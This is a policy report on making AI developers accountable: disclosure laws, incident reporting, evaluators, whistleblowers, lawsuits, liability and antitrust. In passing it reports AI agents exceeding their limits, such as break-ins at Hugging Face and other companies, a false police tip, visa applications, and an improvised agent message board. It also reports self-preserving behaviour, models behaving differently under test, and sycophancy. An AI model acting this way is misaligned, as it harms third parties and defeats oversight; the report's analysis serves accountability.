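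The emails between 12 August and 10 September would show why the Medicare delay happened. If engineers spent those weeks working out what the agent had done, OpenAI was too slow but had an honest reason. If they had finished and managers told them to wait until after a product launch or fundraising round, the delay was concealment. Meeting notes on proposals for better monitoring could similarly show whether OpenAI overlooked a problem or chose not to find out about it.

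To tell whether a developer suppressed economic research, one would need the unpublished drafts and the reviewers' comments. A company can reasonably reject a bad study, so the documents would have to show whether it held unfavourable findings to a stricter standard than favourable ones. Researchers should also compare internal risk estimates with public statements from the same month, much as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon's forecasts. If a developer's safety staff put a risk at 10 per cent while its spokesmen called it remote, that would be strong evidence of denial. Evidence that spokesmen had warned of risks the staff considered remote would support the critics who think the warnings are marketing.

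OpenAI has announced a pilot programme in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will get access to unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. The evaluators may find incidents that OpenAI missed, but their listed access doesn't include the emails in which managers decided what to tell the public.

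## What must developers disclose, and who checks it?

The evaluators in OpenAI's pilot programme will see only what the company has agreed to show them. Laws could give outsiders more access or make developers publish the evidence themselves. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on disclosure by AI developers, and the White House had demanded incident reports. But the two most detailed state laws let developers choose the tests, and the state laws probably don't cover most of the break-ins of 2026.

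### Five sets of rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

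| Rule | Who it covers | What they must publish or report | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; a report on each new model; critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | No known penalty; alleged breaches by OpenAI |
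| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus a statement of ownership | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
| Illinois: SB 315, from early 2027 | – | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | – | Not yet in force |
| European Union: AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Summary of training data; technical documents for regulators; serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information; no breach announced |
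| US government: Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | None stated | Demands to Anthropic |

The Illinois entries come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), and a dash marks a point it doesn't cover. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

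The state fines are tiny relative to these companies' revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The European maximum rises with a company's revenue. For Anthropic, it would be about $138 million based on 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (L.A. Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026), and $2.4 billion based on its November 2026 run rate of $81 billion.

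### Do the rules require any tests?

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, according to Arab48's Arabic-language article on the Act's enforcement (2026). A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and in most cases it also calls for independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

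SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise the results when it releases a model, but the law doesn't prescribe any tests. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California left out the annual outside audits and pre-training safety procedures in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The RAISE Act works the same way as SB 53. Both laws make a developer's promises binding, so it can't quietly drop a test it has promised to run, but it can choose to promise very little.

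The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by leaving promised risk ratings out of its model reports, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. The company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such ratings.

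OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and describes the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. However, the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The dispute depends on the wording of OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI promised only to rate its models, it may have complied by doing so privately, but if it promised to publish the ratings, it has broken the law. Other developers may conclude that a vague framework carries the least legal risk. California could collect at most $3 million for three violations.

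California has so far used older laws against OpenAI. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company for more information about its security incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times.

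### Which incidents count?

The state laws require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and the insurance publisher IRMI lists four kinds for New York. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The third is theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. The fourth, which counts even if no one is harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

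The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the last kind of reportable incident could apply. One argument for reporting it is that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack rather than trying to provoke deception. But OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer, and that one break-in doesn't show a much higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the definition.

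Even when an incident counts, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers it. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). That was more than two months after the tip, but perhaps only a week or two after Anthropic discovered it. A 15-day rule that runs from discovery penalizes developers for reporting late but not for taking too long to detect an incident.

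The reports also don't go to the people affected. California's reports go to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential and will publish an anonymized summary once a year. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, but could still have waited another two weeks to email Australia.

New York will let the public report incidents too, according to IRMI, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the state without waiting for the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that independent reporting is urgent because many agents run on open models that no frontier developer monitors. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. India's deadline is much shorter than those of the American states.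 Its computer emergency team requires reports of AI security incidents within six hours, according to *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* (The Indian Express).

### Europe's dispute over models still in testing

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an inquiry. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that causes death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously harms property. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably did none of these, and that guidance extending the definition to cybersecurity breaches isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

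Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, the EU will have little authority over testing, when most of the known incidents happened.

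The AI Office has a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives to a state. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can demand documents from a developer, fine the developer for wrong or incomplete answers, and evaluate the model if the answers aren't good enough. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect.

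### What the White House has demanded

In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications on a live government website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

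A task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting a week later. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. They could also affect the state laws, because New York can accept federal laws or guidance in place of its own reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Congress could go further and override the states. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its leaked draft of a federal bill would have replaced much state law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

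On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines an incident more usefully than any of the state laws do. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition doesn't require death or any other harm, so the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications would probably both count. The agencies also ask for reports of near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

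A wider definition would bring in more evidence, but companies may be less willing to write it down. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what the company knew and when. Aviation offers a partial answer. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA usually escape a penalty, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule could work for AI near-misses, but if it also covered serious break-ins, a developer could avoid a penalty for one just by reporting it.

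### What a stock-market listing reveals

A company that lists its shares in the United States must answer many questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can't omit facts if doing so would mislead investors. If its registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. This makes the statement more reliable than a blog post, although the company has no general duty to reveal everything that matters.

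Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it before listing in November. In a risk section of about 94 pages, Anthropic said that some of its models had shown "self-preserving" behaviour, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that someone might inadvertently disable its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

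The filing reveals far more about money than about safety. Investors learned that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but the long lists of things that "may" go wrong give little indication of how often they already have. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and thinks it plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The law does limit how companies can describe their risks. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, because after finding a serious security flaw in its social network Google+, it had told them its risks were unchanged.

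Securities law also judges an incident by its potential cost to investors, not its potential harm to the public. Suppose an incident has a 1 per cent chance of costing Anthropic $5 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, which is 1.1 per cent of its 2025 revenue but 0.06 per cent of its annualised revenue in November 2026. The same incident therefore matters less to investors as the company grows. Google and Meta have been public companies for years, but a failure in one of their models would probably matter little to their shareholders.

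Listed companies must announce important cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding they are important. But this rule covers the security of a company's own systems and data, so it doesn't clearly apply when the company's model breaks into someone else's. OpenAI has none of these duties yet. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead for now, according to the L.A. Times.

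### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). But SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an alarming log may not qualify, and neither may a contractor who tests models for an outside firm. The protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

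California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report violations of the law. This leaves a gap for dangers that are legal and less than catastrophic. For example, an employee who saw OpenAI's agents using their improvised message board in June might have had no violation to report, because no American AI law clearly required the company to disclose the agents' behavior.

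New York's general law is broader than California's. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. In Europe, workers and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act have been protected since August 2026, but that protection too is limited to breaches.

A federal bill would close both gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of serious dangers to public safety as well as broken laws. Employers couldn't make workers sign these rights away. Neither house had passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

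Anthropic's stock market listing gave its staff another way to report concerns. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If a developer assured investors that it monitored its agents closely and an employee knew that it did not, the employee could report this as possible securities fraud, regardless of the AI laws.

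### What can an outside evaluator find?

An evaluator running a one-off test usually gets access to a model for a few days or weeks before release. The test can reveal a dangerous ability that the developer missed, but not a recent break-in, because the evidence for that is in the company's logs. To measure what the model can do, the evaluator also needs a version with its safeguards turned off. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps too, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

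Annual auditors compare a company's records with its promises. They would quickly have noticed, for example, that OpenAI's reports lacked the risk tiers in its framework. But if an incident happens on a random day, the next annual audit is six months away on average, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and records. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. They could notice problems within days, but only if they can search widely. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx. Suppose that each breach occurred in a single run. An evaluator who reads a random fraction f of the runs has a chance of finding at least one of

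1 − (1 − f)³

Reading a sample of 1,000 runs gives an evaluator about a 2 per cent chance of finding a rare incident. For a 90 per cent chance, the evaluator would have to read about 75,000 runs. Reading samples is therefore impractical for finding rare incidents, and the evaluator needs to search all the logs with software of their own choosing. The limits on Apollo Research's access in OpenAI's pilot appear to rule out such a search.

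Even a full search of the logs will miss runs that aren't in them. The evaluator could compare the logs with the company's bills for computing power, since a large unlogged run would still have used chips. To learn whether managers ignored a warning, the evaluator would also need to see the security team's alerts and speak privately with staff.

Developers have good reasons to be wary of giving this much access. Evaluators could leak a model's parameters or customers' private conversations, and one who works with several developers could carry secrets between them. Making evaluators work on the developer's machines lowers that risk but also lets the developer watch what they look at.

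The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for much less. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary statement of principles. The companies can in effect choose their own auditors and oversight bodies, according to 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026).

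### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish?

There is good experimental evidence that it matters who hires an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

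Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants also cut their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether payment, selection or checking mattered most. AI evaluations are harder to check than smoke measurements, because two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

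Concentration makes evaluators more financially dependent on each developer they assess. An evaluator with 50 equal clients risks 2 per cent of its income if it upsets one, while an evaluator with only five equal clients, all frontier developers, risks 20 per cent. But having few developers also makes close supervision cheaper, since five teams of embedded evaluators could cover all of them.

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, tries to avoid this conflict by taking no payment from developers for its evaluations. It relies on donations, though developers have given it free model access and computing credits. Donors can create conflicts too. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, are among the largest donors to AI safety research generally. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. People who share friends, former employers and funders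 may judge one another too kindly even if nobody asks them to.

METR has criticised developers in public, which is some evidence of its independence. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the method behind Anthropic's report on the risks of its models, although it agreed that the risk was low. METR also employs former lab employees, who know where to look for problems. But it still depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes its findings can choose not to invite it back.

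Other evaluators, such as the security company Irregular, sell their services to developers. They can argue that thorough tests are expensive, that charities can't pay for all of them, and that accountants are also paid by the companies they audit. But accountants work under much stricter rules. After Enron collapsed in 2001, followed by its auditor Arthur Andersen, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of listed companies and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector. The UK's AI Security Institute is funded by taxpayers, so it doesn't depend on developers' payments, but it has no legal power to demand access.

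Independent findings are also of little use to the public if the evaluator can't publish them. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside lab, but Google didn't tell the public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment nearly two months later. A developer may need to remove details that would help hackers, but the evaluator should then be free to say that something is missing and whether it would change the conclusion.

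New York already has part of what it would need to copy the Gujarat reform. Large developers will pay a share of the state's costs of running the disclosure system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A similar levy could pay for state-assigned evaluators, so that no developer could choose its own evaluator or dismiss one for finding too many problems. That would take a new law, because the RAISE Act doesn't require outside evaluations.

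## Can lawsuits bring out what the companies know?

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over emails, test results and meeting notes that it would never choose to show an outside evaluator. Most of what historians know about the tobacco companies came out this way, but only in the 1990s, some 40 years after Teague's review. Other companies have settled cases on terms that kept their records secret.

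### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other the evidence it asks for. The plaintiff's lawyers send written questions, request documents and question employees under oath. In federal court they can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the case and not privileged. If a company destroys evidence, the judge can fine it or tell the jury to assume the evidence was damaging.

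Plaintiffs often get no evidence from a company until they have defeated a motion to dismiss, in which the judge decides whether the conduct they allege would be illegal if it happened. Judges also commonly order both sides to keep what they receive from each other confidential until someone uses it in court. A plaintiff can therefore collect millions of pages and settle before the public has read any of them.

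### Minnesota's 35 million pages

In August 1994 Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the large cigarette companies, along with their joint research council and lobbying group. Over nearly four years, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained about 35 million pages. One person reading a page a minute during working hours would need almost 300 years to read them all. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick therefore also made the companies hand over the indexes their own lawyers had compiled.

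The companies held back more than 200,000 documents by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice. Their lawyers had managed some of the research, so the companies could claim privilege for scientific papers too. But privilege doesn't cover communications that further a crime or fraud. A court-appointed special master sorted the documents into categories, read samples, and recommended releasing about 39,000. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused to step in on 6 April 1998. By then the suit was almost 44 months old and the trial had been running since January.

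The tobacco companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998, just before the jury was due to decide. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and to keep two document warehouses, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, open to the public for ten years. Attorney General Hubert Humphrey III had insisted on disclosure as well as money. Without the archive, each later plaintiff would have had to fight for the same papers. The federal government used them in its racketeering case, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps millions of the documents online.

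By contrast, Kentucky settled its case against Purdue Pharma in 2015. Purdue paid $24 million and admitted no wrongdoing, and the state agreed to destroy its copies of millions of pages of documents. Some records survived under seal in a county courthouse, including testimony by Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue. The public could not read his testimony until 2019, after the news site STAT had spent three years in court seeking its release.

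Plaintiffs have a reason to accept such terms. If a company expects publication to bring $500 million in new claims, it will pay up to that much extra for secrecy. The plaintiff gets the extra money, while later victims bear the cost. A state attorney general should care more about those victims than a private plaintiff does, but Kentucky shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### The cases against AI developers

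The table lists the main legal actions against AI developers. The entries for records are inferences from the claims in each case, since discovery covers only what is relevant to those claims.

| Action | Legal theory | Remedy sought | Records it could reach | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September 2026 | Unfair or deceptive practices | None yet | Incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy; testimony | No case announced by 4 November |
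| Florida against OpenAI and Altman, 1 June | Deception, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Penalties, damages, profits; no new models without outside oversight | Safety tests and internal warnings about ChatGPT | Request to halt new models pending in mid-November |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | Deception, public nuisance, misuse of children's data | Penalties, damages, profits; changes to ChatGPT; limits on self-improving models | The same, plus some records on agents | Eight separate cases, none yet tried |
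| Four nonprofits against five developers, 12 November | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | A ban on developing more capable models | Loss-of-control records at all five | Awaiting the companies' answer in court |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | Public nuisance, unfair or fraudulent practices | Abatement, injunction, penalties | The full list of incidents; oversight records | No ruling on the allegations |
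| Private injury suits, mainly against OpenAI | Wrongful death and related claims | Mainly damages | Users' conversations; decisions to release models | Many combined in one California proceeding |

The FTC can get documents without suing. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later it ordered Anthropic executives to testify, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received similar orders but did not name them. The investigation also covers METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). METR's files could show whether developers stopped it from publishing any of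 its findings, though outside evaluators may write less candidly if they expect the government to read their notes.

The FTC usually has to keep what it collects confidential, so the public may see little of it unless the agency sues. Ferguson, its chairman, has already taken a position on whether the AI systems acted on their own. He told Reuters in September that the logs showed them following instructions, according to Infobae. If he is right, developers can't blame a "rogue" model for what it did.

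The eight states, most of them led by Republicans, filed separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge, which is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Discovery could quickly settle whether it did, because the company's own accounts should show how it used its chips. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. That count makes it much harder for OpenAI to argue that records of the Hugging Face attack are irrelevant to a case about children and chatbots.

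OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July attack, according to Arab News. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' examples may be from before then.

The states also want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). There is no agreed test for such alignment, so a judge who granted the order would have to either ban these models or choose between rival experts. Florida's request for outside oversight is easier to enforce. Forty-two attorneys general have also subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's tendency to flatter them, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar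 IPO Filing*.

The nonprofits' suit is the only one of these court cases that could open the files of Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the suit relies heavily on the executives' own public warnings. Because those warnings would help the companies rebut a charge of deception, the plaintiffs argue instead that the companies' conduct is unfair and a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. An early obstacle is that California lets private plaintiffs use its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to fight the practice. If these groups meet it, they would still have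 to persuade one state judge to stop an industry.

Private plaintiffs concentrate on harm to individual users. In seven suits filed in November 2025, they claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If those warnings exist, discovery should produce them. Courts have rejected attempts to shield chatbots with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). Character.AI, a chatbot company, has settled its cases on undisclosed terms, so those suits may never reveal much about its internal records.

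Discovery is also hard on plaintiffs. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's lawyers then asked for a list of everyone who had attended his memorial.

A rival can bear these costs more easily. In Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business, his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written to board members criticising Sam Altman's honesty with colleagues, and his testimony became public in 2025. But a competitor looks for documents that help it win, and those may have nothing to do with safety.

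### Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement over teenage users is the nearest recent precedent. Twenty-nine states had sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. Discovery in the wider litigation brought out a 2020 study in which people felt better after a week without Facebook. It also produced testimony from Instagram's former head of safety, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, that the company would suspend an account for sexual solicitation only on the 17th violation. Meta said it had since switched to immediate removal.

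The trial began in Oakland on 18 August and was expected to last through October. On 26 August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The head of Instagram had started testifying the day before, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify later. The states got their changes years sooner than they might have after appeals, but lost the chance to question Zuckerberg before that jury.

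Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day by default and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also give an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources", and the auditor can speak to the attorneys general, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The court order would forbid Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. An auditor who can report to the states is more independent than most AI evaluators, but the public doesn't get the kind of access that Minnesota won.

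Meta will spread the payments over ten years, and a year's share equals about three days of its 2025 revenue. About 30 per cent of the total is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and together pay the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The daily limit would also fall to one hour if Meta's main rivals joined. Such conditions are practical only in a concentrated market, where three or four companies can set the standard for nearly every user. OpenAI has likewise asked the states for rules that apply to the whole AI industry.

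Florida and New Mexico rejected the deal, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Their cases could still bring out evidence that the settling states gave up the chance to present.

### What lawsuits miss

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. If a developer replaces its models every six months, a case as long as Minnesota's would outlast seven generations of models. The documents could still show how managers treat warnings, but they would come too late to prevent harm from the model that prompted the suit. The duty to preserve evidence starts earlier, as soon as a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic should already be keeping everything relevant to the FTC's demands.

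Companies may respond to lawsuits by writing less down. For years, Google set many employees' chats to delete automatically after 24 hours. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that it had failed to preserve chats for an antitrust case, and another federal judge later criticised how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. An AI developer can't easily do without test logs, because its engineers need them to improve the models. It could much more easily stop its staff from writing down how dangerous they think a result is, which would remove the evidence needed to tell concealment from an honest mistake.

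Another weakness of consumer-protection law is that it works best when a company misleads its own customers. Hugging Face and the Australian government lost control of their systems, but not because they believed OpenAI's advertising. Public nuisance law could cover such victims, though courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the trial judge had applied nuisance law too broadly.

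### Liability before the harm

Liability can also make a company more careful before anyone is hurt, if it expects to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected damages by $50 million a year (0.5 per cent of $10 billion), which is more than it costs.

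The incentive fails when the damage is larger than the company. If a precaution reduces the annual chance of an accident by Δ, the accident would cost H, and the owners have only A to lose, the precaution is worth

Δ × H to society, but only Δ × min(H, A) to the owners

Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm, the company has $200 billion in assets, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would lower the annual chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion a year but the owners' by only $1 billion, so they wouldn't buy it. They also have no financial reason to prefer a $200 billion disaster to a $20 trillion one, because they would lose $200 billion either way.

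The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. For example, if a practice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million. If it also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a minor accident, a $1 billion penalty per accident would make the company bear that full expected loss. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For an accident like the Hugging Face attack, where the direct damage seems to have been small, damages within that limit would be far too low to reflect the risk of catastrophe.

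Insurance makes a developer pay for a risk before any damage occurs. An insurer that covered $50 billion of damage at a 1 per cent annual risk would need a premium of at least $500 million a year, and a precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $250 million straight away. To set the premium, the insurer would also want to see incident records and inspect the company's safeguards, so it would get some of the evidence without a lawsuit.

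Insurers depend on having many clients whose losses are unrelated. With 10,000 houses, they can predict the year's fires fairly well. With five developers and the risk above, they would collect $2.5 billion a year and usually pay nothing, but one accident would use up 20 years of premiums. A fault shared by several developers' models would be worse. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe is therefore plausible.

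American nuclear operators handle this problem with a pool. Each reactor has about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 or so reactors must contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides who pays. A pool would give each AI developer a strong reason to worry about its competitors' safety, but to cover a $1 trillion accident, five developers would have to contribute $200 billion each.

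## What can competition law do about the concentration?

An insurance pool for AI developers would be weak mainly because it would have so few members, and competition authorities can't create new frontier developers. But they can stop a leading company from buying a possible rival or from using its strength in one layer of the supply chain to take over the next. After a serious breach, they can sometimes get a court to break up the company. The table lists their tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

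| Tool | Harm it addresses | Main legal basis | Use on AI companies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market study | Contracts and practices that regulators can't see | Section 6(b) of the US FTC Act; UK Enterprise Act | American, British and French studies |
| Merger review | Purchases that remove rivals or cut them off | Clayton Act; EU Merger Regulation | Run:ai cleared; Hugging Face under inquiry |
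| Limits on partnerships and stakes | Investors with influence over a competitor | Clayton Act | US request that Google sell its AI stakes, later dropped |
| Non-discrimination duty | Suppliers that disadvantage customers who compete with them | EU law on abuse of dominance; Digital Markets Act | Italian order and EU case on chatbots in WhatsApp |
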